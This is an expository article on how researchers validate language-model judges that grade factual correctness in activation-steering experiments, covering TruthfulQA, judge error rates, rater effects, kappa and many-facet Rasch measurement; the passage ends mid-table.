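# Validating language-model judges of factual correctness in activation-steering studies

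## What does it mean to grade a steered model's answers?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it generates text, without changing its trained weights or the user's question. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less toxic, or more inclined to bring up a chosen subject. To learn whether steering worked, they have to grade the steered model's answers. One experiment can produce thousands of answers, so the grader is often a second language model, called the judge. A claim that steering improved factual accuracy depends on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones in both steered and unsteered text.

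### Activations and steering vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, and every layer updates the numbers by adding to them. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts them into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, and repeats this with the longer text.

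A steering vector is a list of numbers of the same length as the activations it will change. The usual recipe takes examples that show some behaviour and examples that do not, runs both sets through the model, and subtracts the average activations of the second set from those of the first. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, write the intervention as

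$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\lambda$ the steering strength. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early attempt to steer a model towards factual truth. Li and colleagues suspected that a model's activations can contain the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. They used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that each invite a popular misconception. For example, one question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the false answer is seven years of bad luck.

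The benchmark supplies several true and several false answers to each question, which gave Li and colleagues 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. They ran the pairs through the model LLaMA-7B, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained a probe on each head. A probe here is a simple linear classifier that predicts, from one head's output, whether the answer is true. For many heads the probe did no better than chance. The best one reached 83.3% on pairs it had not seen. The team kept only the heads with the most accurate probes and, for each, took the direction $\theta$ that runs from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. While the model writes, the method replaces the output $a$ of each selected head with

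$$a + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The push is the same at every token and for every question. After trying a range of settings on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15. Applied to Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the share of answers that the judge marked true from 55.6% to 88.6%.

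Steering strength has no common unit, so a strength of 15 can change a model's activations by very different amounts in two different papers. Inference-Time Intervention measures strength in standard deviations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales it to the size of each token's activation. Deshpande and colleagues used strengths between 0.1 and 1.0 when they steered all layers of a model, and between 7 and 19 when they steered a single layer.

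### From a shifted activation to a claim

Suppose a team collects 817 unsteered answers and 817 steered ones. A judge grades each answer, and the team compares the two sets' average grades to draw a conclusion about the steering vector. The team might conclude modestly that steering at this strength makes more answers correct, or more boldly that the vector represents truth inside the model or that the selected heads are where the model processes it. Averaging over more answers does not remove the judge's grading errors. If the steered answers are shorter, more hedged or more fluent, and the judge's grades depend on those features, the averages can differ even if both sets are equally correct.

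Li and colleagues' results show that the measured effect of steering can depend heavily on whether the model's written answers are graded. In one comparison on LLaMA-7B, their method raised judged truthfulness from 31.6% to 49.1%. The score on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which needs no judge because it only checks whether the model gives a true option a higher probability than the false ones, rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. These results can both be right, because a model that writes "I have no comment" more often will gain truthfulness without changing how it ranks a fixed list of options. But we can't tell from the judged score alone whether the model states more facts or only fewer falsehoods, and here the multiple-choice score gives almost no support to the idea that it states more facts.

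Li and colleagues also steered the model along random directions as a control. Judged truthfulness rose only from 31.6% to 32.3%, compared with 45.1% for their best truthful direction under the same protocol. This rules out the idea that any steering at all would raise the judge's scores. But the random steering barely changed the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the team used to measure the shift in next-token probabilities, was 0.02 for the random direction and 0.27 for the truthful one. The control therefore leaves open how the judge would grade text that steering had altered as heavily as the truthful direction did, but in a way irrelevant to truth.

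Li and colleagues do not claim to understand what Inference-Time Intervention does to the model's internal representations, and later work supports their caution. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose heads by a different procedure, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct their top 48 had minimal overlap with the 48 that Inference-Time Intervention selects. Across the models they tested, steering with their selection improved truthfulness results by 20% on average relative to the older method. Two nearly separate sets of heads can both raise the grade, so a higher grade is poor evidence that either set is where a model handles truth.

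### Three kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge in this literature is a model that researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, for one benchmark. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 examples, each consisting of a TruthfulQA question, an answer, and a label of true or false. Some of the answers were the benchmark's reference answers, and the rest came from models of the time and were labeled by human graders. A second fine-tuned model graded whether answers were informative. The judge receives only the question and the new answer, so it relies on what it learned in training to tell whether the answer is right. Xenos and colleagues still use this design, grading TruthfulQA answers with two fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models, one for truth and one for informativeness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal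 Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) does the same. The original judge was trained on answers from GPT-2, GPT-3 and their contemporaries, none of them steered, so this kind of judge may not accurately grade the answers of a heavily steered modern model.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, without special training. Many such judges also see a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters rather than on steering, includes a typical prompt. The judge receives a question from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, with the reference answer and the model's answer. It must return one of three letters: A if the answer gives the same information as the reference and adds nothing contradictory, B if it is wrong, incomplete or contradictory, and C if it is a refusal,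 an admission of ignorance, or too vague to make a factual claim.

A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two statements, not supply the fact itself, but the rules for that comparison vary. In the grading prompt of *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a false statement counts as incorrect even when the model hedges it with a phrase such as "I think". *Grad Detect* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, has a third label for answers that express uncertainty "without committing to a response". An answer that gives a wrong date and adds that it might be another one could be labeled either incorrect or uncertain, depending on the prompt. Neither paper is about steering, but if a steering vector makes a model hedge more, the choice of grading prompt partly determines whether the model's accuracy seems to change.

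Deshpande and colleagues used the remaining kind of judge, one prompted with a rubric and no reference answer. They steered models towards hallucination to produce training data for systems that detect it. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, read the user's prompt and the steered response and scored the response from 1 for entirely factual to 5 for mostly inaccurate or fabricated. It also had to copy out up to seven consecutive words that best justified the score. The rubric defines a hallucination as a statement that departs from, misinterprets or contradicts factual knowledge, but the judge has only its own knowledge to check against. If it shares a misconception with the steered model, this set-up cannot expose the error.

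### Why an answer that says nothing can be true

Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting something false. Refusals and true but irrelevant remarks both meet this definition, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 TruthfulQA questions would count as perfectly truthful.

Their human graders chose from thirteen labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, and counted an answer as true if it scored 0.5 or above. Answering a question about smashing a mirror with "You smash a mirror" is a tautology and scores 1.0. Answering "No" when asked why veins appear blue has no truth value, but it scores 0.5 and so passes. An outright contradiction scores 0.49 and fails. These rules matter for steering because strong steering can damage text, and the scheme, applied literally, counts some damaged text as truthful.

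Lin and colleagues therefore graded informativeness separately, by whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The tautology about the mirror scores 0.0 and "I have no comment" scores 0.1. A false answer can still be informative, as with "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", which scores 0.7. UnifiedQA-60M, the smallest question-answering model of its family in the original tests, gave true answers 58.0% of the time, level with the best prompt for the much larger GPT-3. But most of those true answers were uninformative, and only 8.0% of all its answers were both true and informative, compared with 21.4% for GPT-3.

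Steering studies usually multiply the two scores. Xenos and colleagues, for instance, multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones. This product is not the percentage of answers that are both true and informative. For UnifiedQA-60M, 58.0% true times 49.2% informative gives 28.5%, more than three times the actual 8.0%, because most of its true answers were uninformative. The discrepancy shrinks when nearly all answers are informative, as they are in many recent steering results. It grows if steering makes some answers true but uninformative and others informative but false.

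The separate scores are worth reading even when their product improves. When Skifstad and colleagues tested ActAdd, an older steering method, on Gemma-2-2B, it raised the true score from 50.6% to 67.9% but lowered the informative score from 96.1% to 86.8%. The product rose by about ten points. Steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 51.9% to 35.3%.

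### Counting a judge's errors

To measure a judge's errors, we need a set of answers with trusted labels. As an invented example, suppose 120 of 200 answers are truly correct and the judge grades all 200 as follows.

| | Judge marks correct | Judge marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Truly incorrect | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct, here 108 out of 120, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Youden's J adds the two and subtracts one:

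$$J = 0.90 + 0.75 - 1 = 0.65$$

J is also the judge's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. This judge passes 90% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones, so its J is 0.65. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often has a J of 0, even if its other figures look good.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the trusted labels, lacks this property. Lin and colleagues' comparisons included a trivial metric that calls every answer false. On GPT-3's answers to a prompt that encouraged conspiracy theories, it matched the human labels 87.5% of the time because that share of the answers was false. Its specificity is 1 and its sensitivity is 0, so its J is 0.

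The calculation requires each answer to be labeled either correct or incorrect. With a three-way scheme like the one in *Cortex*, a researcher must first decide whether to count non-answers as incorrect or exclude them, and this decision can change the result when one arm contains more of them. The trusted labels also contain errors. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, the researcher's choices differed from theirs on 7%, which they attributed partly to haste.

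### What examiners call these errors

In research on human exam markers, severity is a consistent tendency to give scores that are too low, and leniency is the opposite, measured against other raters or a benchmark (Eckes, 2017, *Rater effects*). Eckes calls this the most pervasive and damaging of the rater effects. For a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect, more severity means lower sensitivity and higher specificity. The judge in the table is slightly lenient, passing 128 answers when 120 were correct. Its 32 wrong verdicts mostly cancel out in that total, so a judge with no overall severity or leniency can still make many errors. Psychometricians often estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which places answer quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty on one log-odds scale.

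Halo is the influence of a general impression, or of one quality, on the score for a different quality. A judge shows halo if it grades doubtful claims more leniently because the paragraph is fluent and confident. Central tendency is a tendency to score near the middle of the scale. It can occur on a five-point rubric like the one for hallucination, but not when the only verdicts are correct and incorrect. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time. A prompted judge can drift if its provider updates the model without changing its name. A team that graded its unsteered answers in March and its steered answers in June could then mistake the effect of the update for an effect of steering.

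Differential rater functioning is most directly relevant to steering experiments. It occurs when a rater is stricter or more lenient towards one group than towards another of equal quality. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for steered and unsteered answers, its errors shrink the measured difference between them, but a judge that is more lenient towards steered answers can produce a difference where none exists.

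Researchers often validate a judge by showing that it agrees with another judge. Deshpande and colleagues report that scores from Haiku correlated with scores from Opus, a larger model by the same company, at between 0.72 and 0.88 in a small trial, and on that basis they used Haiku for the rest of their experiments. This is good evidence that Haiku could replace Opus, but weak evidence that either was right. Eckes warns that high agreement between raters can coexist with low accuracy, and distinguishes methods that compare raters with one another from methods that compare them with an external criterion. If a second judge gave the same 200 verdicts as the judge in the table, the two would agree perfectly and share all 32 errors. Language models learn from much the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions, which TruthfulQA's questions target. Only labels from outside the group of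 judges can expose these shared errors, and Li and colleagues obtained some from human graders who did not know which answers came from the steered model.

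## How have steering studies checked their judges?

Li and colleagues graded their steered answers with GPT-judge, the model that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned for TruthfulQA. GPT-judge was already the standard grader for that benchmark, so the evidence for the judge behind early steering results starts with a test on unsteered answers. Later researchers added human checks, but most of these assess qualities other than factual correctness.

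### GPT-judge before steering

Lin and colleagues reported that GPT-judge agreed with their own grading on 90–96% of answers. To test whether the judge worked on unfamiliar kinds of models, they trained it on answers from some model families and tested it on a family they had left out. A judge trained only on the GPT families matched 90% of their verdicts on UnifiedQA, whose answers look very different, and 89.5% on answers written by a person. However, the training data always included every TruthfulQA question, so these tests covered only new answers to questions the judge had been trained on.

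The full results vary more than the headline figure shows. When Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model different prompts, agreement ranged from 96.2% with the default prompt to 79.8% with one that produced long-form answers. These prompts are a rough stand-in for steering because they change the style of the answers while the model and questions stay the same.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out the judge's errors for each prompt. With the long-form prompt, humans marked 35.7% of the answers true and the judge marked 40.5% true. The two disagreed on 20.2%. If $p$ is the percentage of answers that the judge wrongly passed and $f$ the percentage that it wrongly failed, then

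$$p + f = 20.2, \qquad p - f = 40.5 - 35.7 = 4.8$$

which gives $p = 12.5$ and $f = 7.7$. The judge therefore passed 28.0 of the 35.7 points of true answers, a sensitivity of 0.78, and failed 51.8 of the 64.3 points of false ones, a specificity of 0.81. The table repeats the calculation for three other prompts. It treats the human verdicts as correct and assumes that the published rates and agreement figures describe the same set of verdicts.

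| Prompt given to GPT-3 | True, by humans | True, by judge | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 20.6% | 96.2% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Encourages truth | 58.1% | 57.2% | 95.1% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Encourages falsehood | 12.5% | 12.2% | 93.6% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Long-form | 35.7% | 40.5% | 79.8% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Switching from the default prompt to the long-form one raised the share of true answers by 15.3 percentage points according to the human verdicts, but by 19.9 points according to GPT-judge, almost a third more. For the prompt that encourages falsehood, GPT-judge matched the human verdicts on 93.6% of answers but marked about a quarter of the true answers as false. These mistakes barely lowered overall agreement because only one answer in eight was true.

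Lin and colleagues examined individual errors and found that GPT-judge struggled with answers of several sentences, especially ones that qualified a claim or mixed true and false statements. For example, it marked as false an answer that jokingly named the monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then said it is really the Atlantic salmon. GPT-judge might make similar mistakes if a steering vector makes answers longer or more hedged, although this is an inference from prompted answers.

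GPT-judge still ranked all four prompts in the same order as the humans did. It also ranked the models within each family as they did, even though it disagreed with them on 17% of the answers from the smallest GPT-Neo model. A judge can therefore rank the arms correctly and still get the size of an effect wrong. Similarly, two judges that rank a set of steering methods identically may disagree on many individual answers, so their shared ranking is weak evidence that either could measure a difference of a few points.

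### A blinded check on steered answers

Li and colleagues blindly graded LLaMA-7B's answers with and without Inference-Time Intervention and compared their grades with GPT-judge's. The judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. They did not see it favour either set of answers, and said this was because their method "does not change the style of the generated texts drastically".

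Comparing the judge's errors on steered and unsteered answers is the right check for a steering claim. A judge that is equally lenient in both arms distorts the measured effect much less than one that is lenient only towards steered answers, and a researcher can only tell these apart by checking both arms. The explanation is also plausible, but it limits the result to interventions that leave style mostly unchanged. Stronger steering, or a different method, could change the text enough to need its own check.

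Li and colleagues describe the outcome in two sentences, with no sample size or error rates, so it is hard to know how large a bias they could have missed. A judge's net leniency in an arm is its pass rate minus the humans' pass rate. If a judge disagrees with humans on 10% of answers, equally often in each direction, hand-grading 100 answers per arm gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the difference in net leniency between the arms. Grading answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions in each arm reduces the margin to about 3 points. A team that hand-graded 100 answers per arm could therefore easily see no favouritism while the judge was adding 5 points to the steered score.

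### Checks of concept, fluency and instruction following

Many later steering studies try to make a model bring up a chosen concept, and their judges grade whether it did. *AXBENCH* (2025), a widely used benchmark of this kind, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Its judge gives each text separate scores for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later compared steering methods using the same three criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

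Researchers commonly validate judges like these by correlating their scores with human ratings. Suppose, for example, that five people each rate 30 texts generated with six steering methods. If the judge's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.60, and the humans' scores correlate with one another at 0.64, the judge agrees with a person nearly as well as another person does.

The correlation between human raters also limits how high the judge's correlation with them could go. If the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the judge's, two raters who correlate at 0.64 would each correlate with their shared standard at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$. Even a perfect judge of that standard would therefore correlate with a single rater at no more than 0.80. Dividing the judge's 0.60 by 0.80 gives an estimated correlation of 0.75 between the judge and the standard.

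That correlation is respectable, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too severe or too lenient. It would be the same if the judge added half a point to every score. Adding half a point only to the texts from one method would lower the correlation a little, but readers couldn't identify the cause from the correlation alone. The sample is also too small to examine each method separately. Five people rating 30 texts each makes 150 ratings, or 25 per method if they were spread evenly. With 25 ratings, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.60 runs from 0.27 to 0.80.

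Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, ran a large human check of a judge of this kind. They compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on four models, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. Their judge, OLMo2-32B-IT, scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on the same three criteria as *AXBENCH*. To check it, they drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole experiment, divided them among themselves, and scored them using the judge's instructions, without knowing where any text came from. They all rated a further 30 texts, and their average agreement with one another on these was 0.82.

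Both agreement figures are linear kappas. This statistic compares the average gap between the judge's score and the human's score, $D_o$, with the average gap that would arise if the same scores were paired at random, $D_e$:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The kappa between the judge and the humans was 0.779 for concept expression, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for instruction following. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

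Kappa is lower for fluency than for concept expression, even though the judge and the humans gave the same score slightly more often on fluency (84.5% of the time, against 83.5%). Fluency scores were much less spread out, so a judge could match most of them by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. In the published counts, the average gap between the judge's and the humans' scores was 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for concept expression, but random pairing would have produced a gap of only 0.44 for fluency, compared with 0.96 for concept expression.

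Macocco and colleagues traced the low agreement on instruction following to texts that merely elaborated on the wording of the prompt. These made up most of the 176 cases in which the humans gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. For instance, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", one text defined what a belief is. The judge treated this as following the instruction, while the humans did not. Once the researchers allowed for this mismatch, agreement on instruction following came close to agreement on the other two criteria.

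The diagnosis is useful, but the judge that graded the full experiment was still too lenient towards these definitions, which are a recognisable kind of text. If unsteered models produce more of them than steered models do, the judge will make steered models look worse at following instructions, relative to unsteered ones, than they are.

These results are also the best evidence that checking a judge on one criterion does not validate it on another. With the same judge, raters and texts, kappa ranged from 0.456 to 0.779 depending on the criterion. Correctness probably differs from concept expression even more than these criteria differ from each other, because anyone can tell whether a paragraph is about carrots by reading it, but a judge grading a claim about a date has to know the date or have a reference answer. A high kappa for concept expression is therefore very little evidence of how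 well the same judge would grade facts.

### What pooling the arms can hide

Macocco and colleagues pool texts from many experimental conditions to compute each kappa they report. A pooled kappa can be high even when the judge is badly biased toward some conditions over others.

Suppose a team has 100 unsteered and 100 steered answers, and human graders mark half of each set correct. The judge wrongly fails 10 correct answers in the unsteered set and wrongly passes 10 incorrect answers in the steered set. Over all 200 answers, it agrees with the human graders 90% of the time and passes 100, which is the right number. But it scores the unsteered model at 40% and the steered model at 60%, even though steering did not change accuracy.

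Macocco and colleagues had 48 combinations of model and method, so their 1,200 texts come to about 25 per combination. Some of the steered base models kept repeating the target concept, while the steered instruction-tuned models mostly wrote as though they had not been steered. The judge could rate the base models too harshly and the instruction-tuned models too generously without much effect on the pooled kappa. Grouping the same 1,200 ratings by method alone would leave around 200 in each group, which could help to show whether this happened.

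Among these human checks, only the one by Li and colleagues both graded factual correctness and compared steered with unsteered answers. They did not report error rates, so readers cannot calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm.

### How the choice of answers changes the agreement

Agreement also depends on which answers the human raters see. In one common design, researchers choose pairs in which the judge scored one answer high and the other low, then ask people which answer shows more of the trait. This raises agreement because it leaves out pairs with similar scores. Researchers have checked judges this way in work on persona vectors, which steer a model towards character traits such as sycophancy.

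A small invented example shows how much. Here a human and a judge each rank eight answers from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Eight answers make 28 pairs. The human and the judge prefer the same answer in 21 of them, or 75%, and their rank correlation is 0.69. Suppose the researchers keep only the judge's two highest-ranked answers, G and E, and its two lowest, B and D. The human agrees with the judge on all four pairs of a high answer and a low one, and the rank correlation among the four answers is 1. The check now makes the judge look perfect, although the judge is no better than before.

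The result on extreme pairs shows that the judge can tell a very strong case from a very weak one, which any useful judge must be able to do. A steering experiment usually needs a judge that can also detect smaller differences, because moderate steering may turn a wrong answer into one that is nearly right, or add one false detail to an otherwise good paragraph. A study that grades correctness would make the equivalent mistake if it checked its judge only on answers that are obviously right or obviously wrong.

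The opposite problem arises when the answers are too similar. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which is not a steering study, two annotators scored 102 pairs of entries, only some of which described the same thing. The correlation between human and judge scores was 0.78 to 0.87 for the non-matching pairs under certain prompts, but 0.23 to 0.41 for the matching pairs. The humans had given every matching pair a high score, and with so little variation the rank correlation would be low even for a good judge.

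If steering makes nearly every answer correct, correlation and kappa computed separately for each arm can drop in the steered arm without any change in the judge. Sensitivity and specificity are safer to compare because one uses only the correct answers and the other only the incorrect ones. But they need enough answers of both kinds, and a very successful intervention may leave few incorrect ones to check.

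Some teams remove incoherent text before they analyse their results. If they also remove it before the human check, they test the judge only on the text that is easiest to read. A narrow sample like this can be misleading. If Lin and colleagues had checked GPT-judge only on answers to the default prompt, they would have found a J of 0.89 and missed the 0.59 on long-form answers. Macocco and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from the whole experiment, including the damaged text.

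### When the validation comes from somewhere else

Yang and colleagues took the formula for their overall score from *AXBENCH* and used it to compare 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2. When a study applies an existing scoring scheme to new methods, as this one did, relying on an earlier study's human check saves time. That check can support the general approach, but it can't show that the judge treats the newer methods the same way as the older ones.

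Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, also applied existing benchmarks to a new method. They trained small adapters that change how a model's attention works, then scored the results on *AXBENCH* and two other benchmarks using each benchmark's original procedure. On Llama-3.2-3B, their method scored 1.65 for concept expression on *AXBENCH*, compared with 0.63 for prompting. Using the same procedure for both methods makes the comparison consistent, but human ratings of texts from both would be needed to show whether the judge scores one method's texts too high. On another benchmark, which measures personality traits, the average fluency score was 4.99 or 5.00 for every model and method. A correlation with human raters would mean little there, for the same reason as with the matching pairs.

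Human review of a dataset can also be mistaken for validation of the judge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark of 7,560 samples, each with a question, an answer that shows a target behaviour and an answer that does not. Professional annotators first practised on about a fifth of the data, then two of them checked each item independently and resolved their disagreements. This is good evidence that the sample answers are labelled correctly, but it does not show that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is accurate when it scores the output of steered models from 0 to 4. That output can be repetitive or off-topic in ways that carefully written sample answers are not.

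A borrowed check is even weaker when the judge's scores also decide which results the researchers report. For each method, Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength with the highest average score on the same prompts used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. Part of the reason is that the judge's errors vary with steering strength, so picking the highest score favours a strength at which those errors raise the score. A human check spread over all strengths would provide little evidence of the judge's accuracy at the chosen one.

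Finally, a judge's agreement with humans depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated with three experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with five crowdworkers' ratings at only 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not simply careless. They seem to have applied a different standard, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did.

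Summaries leave more room for taste than factual answers do, so the gap may be smaller when people grade correctness. But human graders can also be wrong about facts. Lin and colleagues had one person answer 250 TruthfulQA questions, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each, and marked 6% of the answers false. Graders working from memory would probably make more mistakes, and a judge that reproduces the same misconceptions would match their grades.

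## How strict or lenient are model judges of factual correctness?

GPT-judge was almost neutral on answers to the default prompt but too lenient on long-form answers. A judge's pass rate depends on both its strictness and the answers it grades, and the many-facet Rasch model was built to separate the two. Researchers have applied it to language models that grade essays, summaries and hate speech, but apparently not to models that grade steered answers for correctness, so using it there is an extrapolation.

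### From right and wrong to log-odds

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960, for tests in which a person gets each item right or wrong. In the form given by Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a guide from a publisher of Rasch software, the log-odds of success equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. To apply this to grading, put an answer in the place of the person and a judge in the place of the item:

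$$\ln \frac{P_{nj}}{1 - P_{nj}} = q_n - s_j$$

Here $P_{nj}$ is the probability that judge $j$ marks answer $n$ correct, $q_n$ is the answer's quality and $s_j$ is the judge's severity. Quality and severity are in logits, the unit of log-odds. The judge marks an answer correct half the time when its quality equals the judge's severity, 73% of the time when its quality is one logit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two logits higher.

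In this model, an answer's quality $q$ is how readily judges accept it, so $q$ can vary even though a factual answer may simply be right or wrong. For example, a rambling paragraph that reaches a date may have a lower $q$ than the bare date, although the two are equally correct.

Suppose all correct answers have a quality of 2 and all incorrect ones a quality of −2. A judge of severity 0 then has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.88, so Youden's J is 0.76. At severity 1, sensitivity falls to 0.73 and specificity rises to 0.95, so J is 0.68. At severity −1, sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.73, so J is again 0.68. Measured in log-odds, the judge separates correct from incorrect answers equally well in all three cases.

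The model assumes that every judge has this same ability. A judge that guesses at random breaks the assumption, and researchers use fit statistics to look for such judges.

### Adding criteria and score thresholds

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts, often on several criteria. The judge that Macocco and colleagues used, for instance, gave 0, 1 or 2 for each of three. The many-facet model handles this by comparing each score with the one just below it:

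$$\ln \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = q_n - d_i - s_j - t_k$$

$P_{nijk}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives answer $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$. The difficulty $d_i$ is higher for criteria on which judges rarely give high scores, and the threshold $t_k$ is how hard it is to move up from score $k-1$ to score $k$. With one criterion and one threshold, the model reduces to the binary model.

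For example, suppose $q - d - s = 0.5$ for an answer and a judge, with thresholds of −1 and 1. The log-odds are 1.5 for scoring 1 rather than 0, and −0.5 for scoring 2 rather than 1. The scores 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities of 12%, 55% and 33%, so the expected score is 1.21. With a judge one logit more severe, it would be 0.79.

The Rasch model's facets are answers, judges and criteria. Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) defines a facet as any part of the measurement situation assumed to affect scores systematically. A researcher could add the grading prompt or the date of grading as facets.

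### How the model separates the judge from the answers

With two judges who give verdicts on the same answers, the separation takes one line. The probability that judge A passes an answer and judge B fails it, divided by the probability of the reverse, is

$$\frac{P(\text{A passes, B fails})}{P(\text{A fails, B passes})} = \frac{e^{q - s_A}}{e^{q - s_B}} = e^{s_B - s_A}$$

The result does not depend on the answer's quality. If judge A alone passes 60 answers out of 1,000 and judge B alone passes 20, then B is stricter by $\ln(60/20) = 1.1$ logits, although their pass rates differ by only four percentage points. The other 920 answers, on which the judges agree, do not affect the estimate.

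With more judges and more facets, software finds the estimates by repeated adjustment. A common method, joint maximum likelihood, starts from rough values, calculates the total score that each judge and each answer should have, and adjusts the values until the expected totals match the observed ones. This works because, in a Rasch model, the total scores contain all the information in the data about quality and severity.

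The judges must grade some of the same answers, or at least be linked through other judges that do. If one judge grades only the unsteered answers and another only the steered ones, the model can't distinguish a stricter judge from worse answers.

The scale also needs a zero point, which the data cannot determine because adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves every predicted probability unchanged. One solution is to set the panel's average severity to zero. A judge with a severity of 0.5 is then half a logit stricter than the average judge, who may be far too lenient. The alternative is to anchor the scale by fixing some values in advance, usually with human scores.

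Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted two scales for nine language models that rated hate speech. One scale used only the models' ratings, and the other took its quality and difficulty values from human ratings. Differences between items can be compared across the two scales, but the raw numbers can't, so they shifted one scale by a constant to give one survey item the same difficulty on both. They then compared the remaining items. The less extreme items had similar spacing on both scales. The most extreme ones, such as whether a comment calls for genocide, were much further apart on the scale based only on the models' ratings.

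### Checking whether the model fits

A fitted model predicts the probability that the judge will pass each answer. The residual is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus that probability. If the model predicts a 90% chance of a pass and the judge fails the answer, the residual is −0.9. Dividing its square by the verdict's variance, $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, gives 9. A pass would have given 0.11. These figures average 1 when the judge behaves as the model predicts.

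Outfit and infit measure how far a judge's verdicts depart from the statistical model's predictions. Outfit weights all verdicts equally, while infit gives more weight to borderline answers, so one bizarre verdict on an obvious case affects it less. Values well above 1 suggest that the judge is erratic or is reacting to something the statistical model leaves out. A judge that is lenient only towards steered answers might raise both statistics a little, but they are a weak test for this fault because they average over hundreds of verdicts.

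It is also worth checking that the estimated thresholds rise with the score. If they don't, some middle score is never the most likely one at any level of quality, so the scale effectively has fewer levels than labels. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds did not rise consistently for three of their ten items, including the one on violence. The models nevertheless agreed well on that item, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1) of 0.758. The five-point hallucination rubric in the steering study by Deshpande and colleagues could have the same fault, and their comparison of Haiku with Opus would not have revealed it.

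### Severity cancels in log-odds but not in percentage points

Suppose steering raises an answer's quality from 0 to 0.5. Three judges that differ only in severity would then pass it at these rates.

| Judge's severity | Before steering | After steering | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 0.5 |
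| 2 (severe) | 11.9% | 18.2% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

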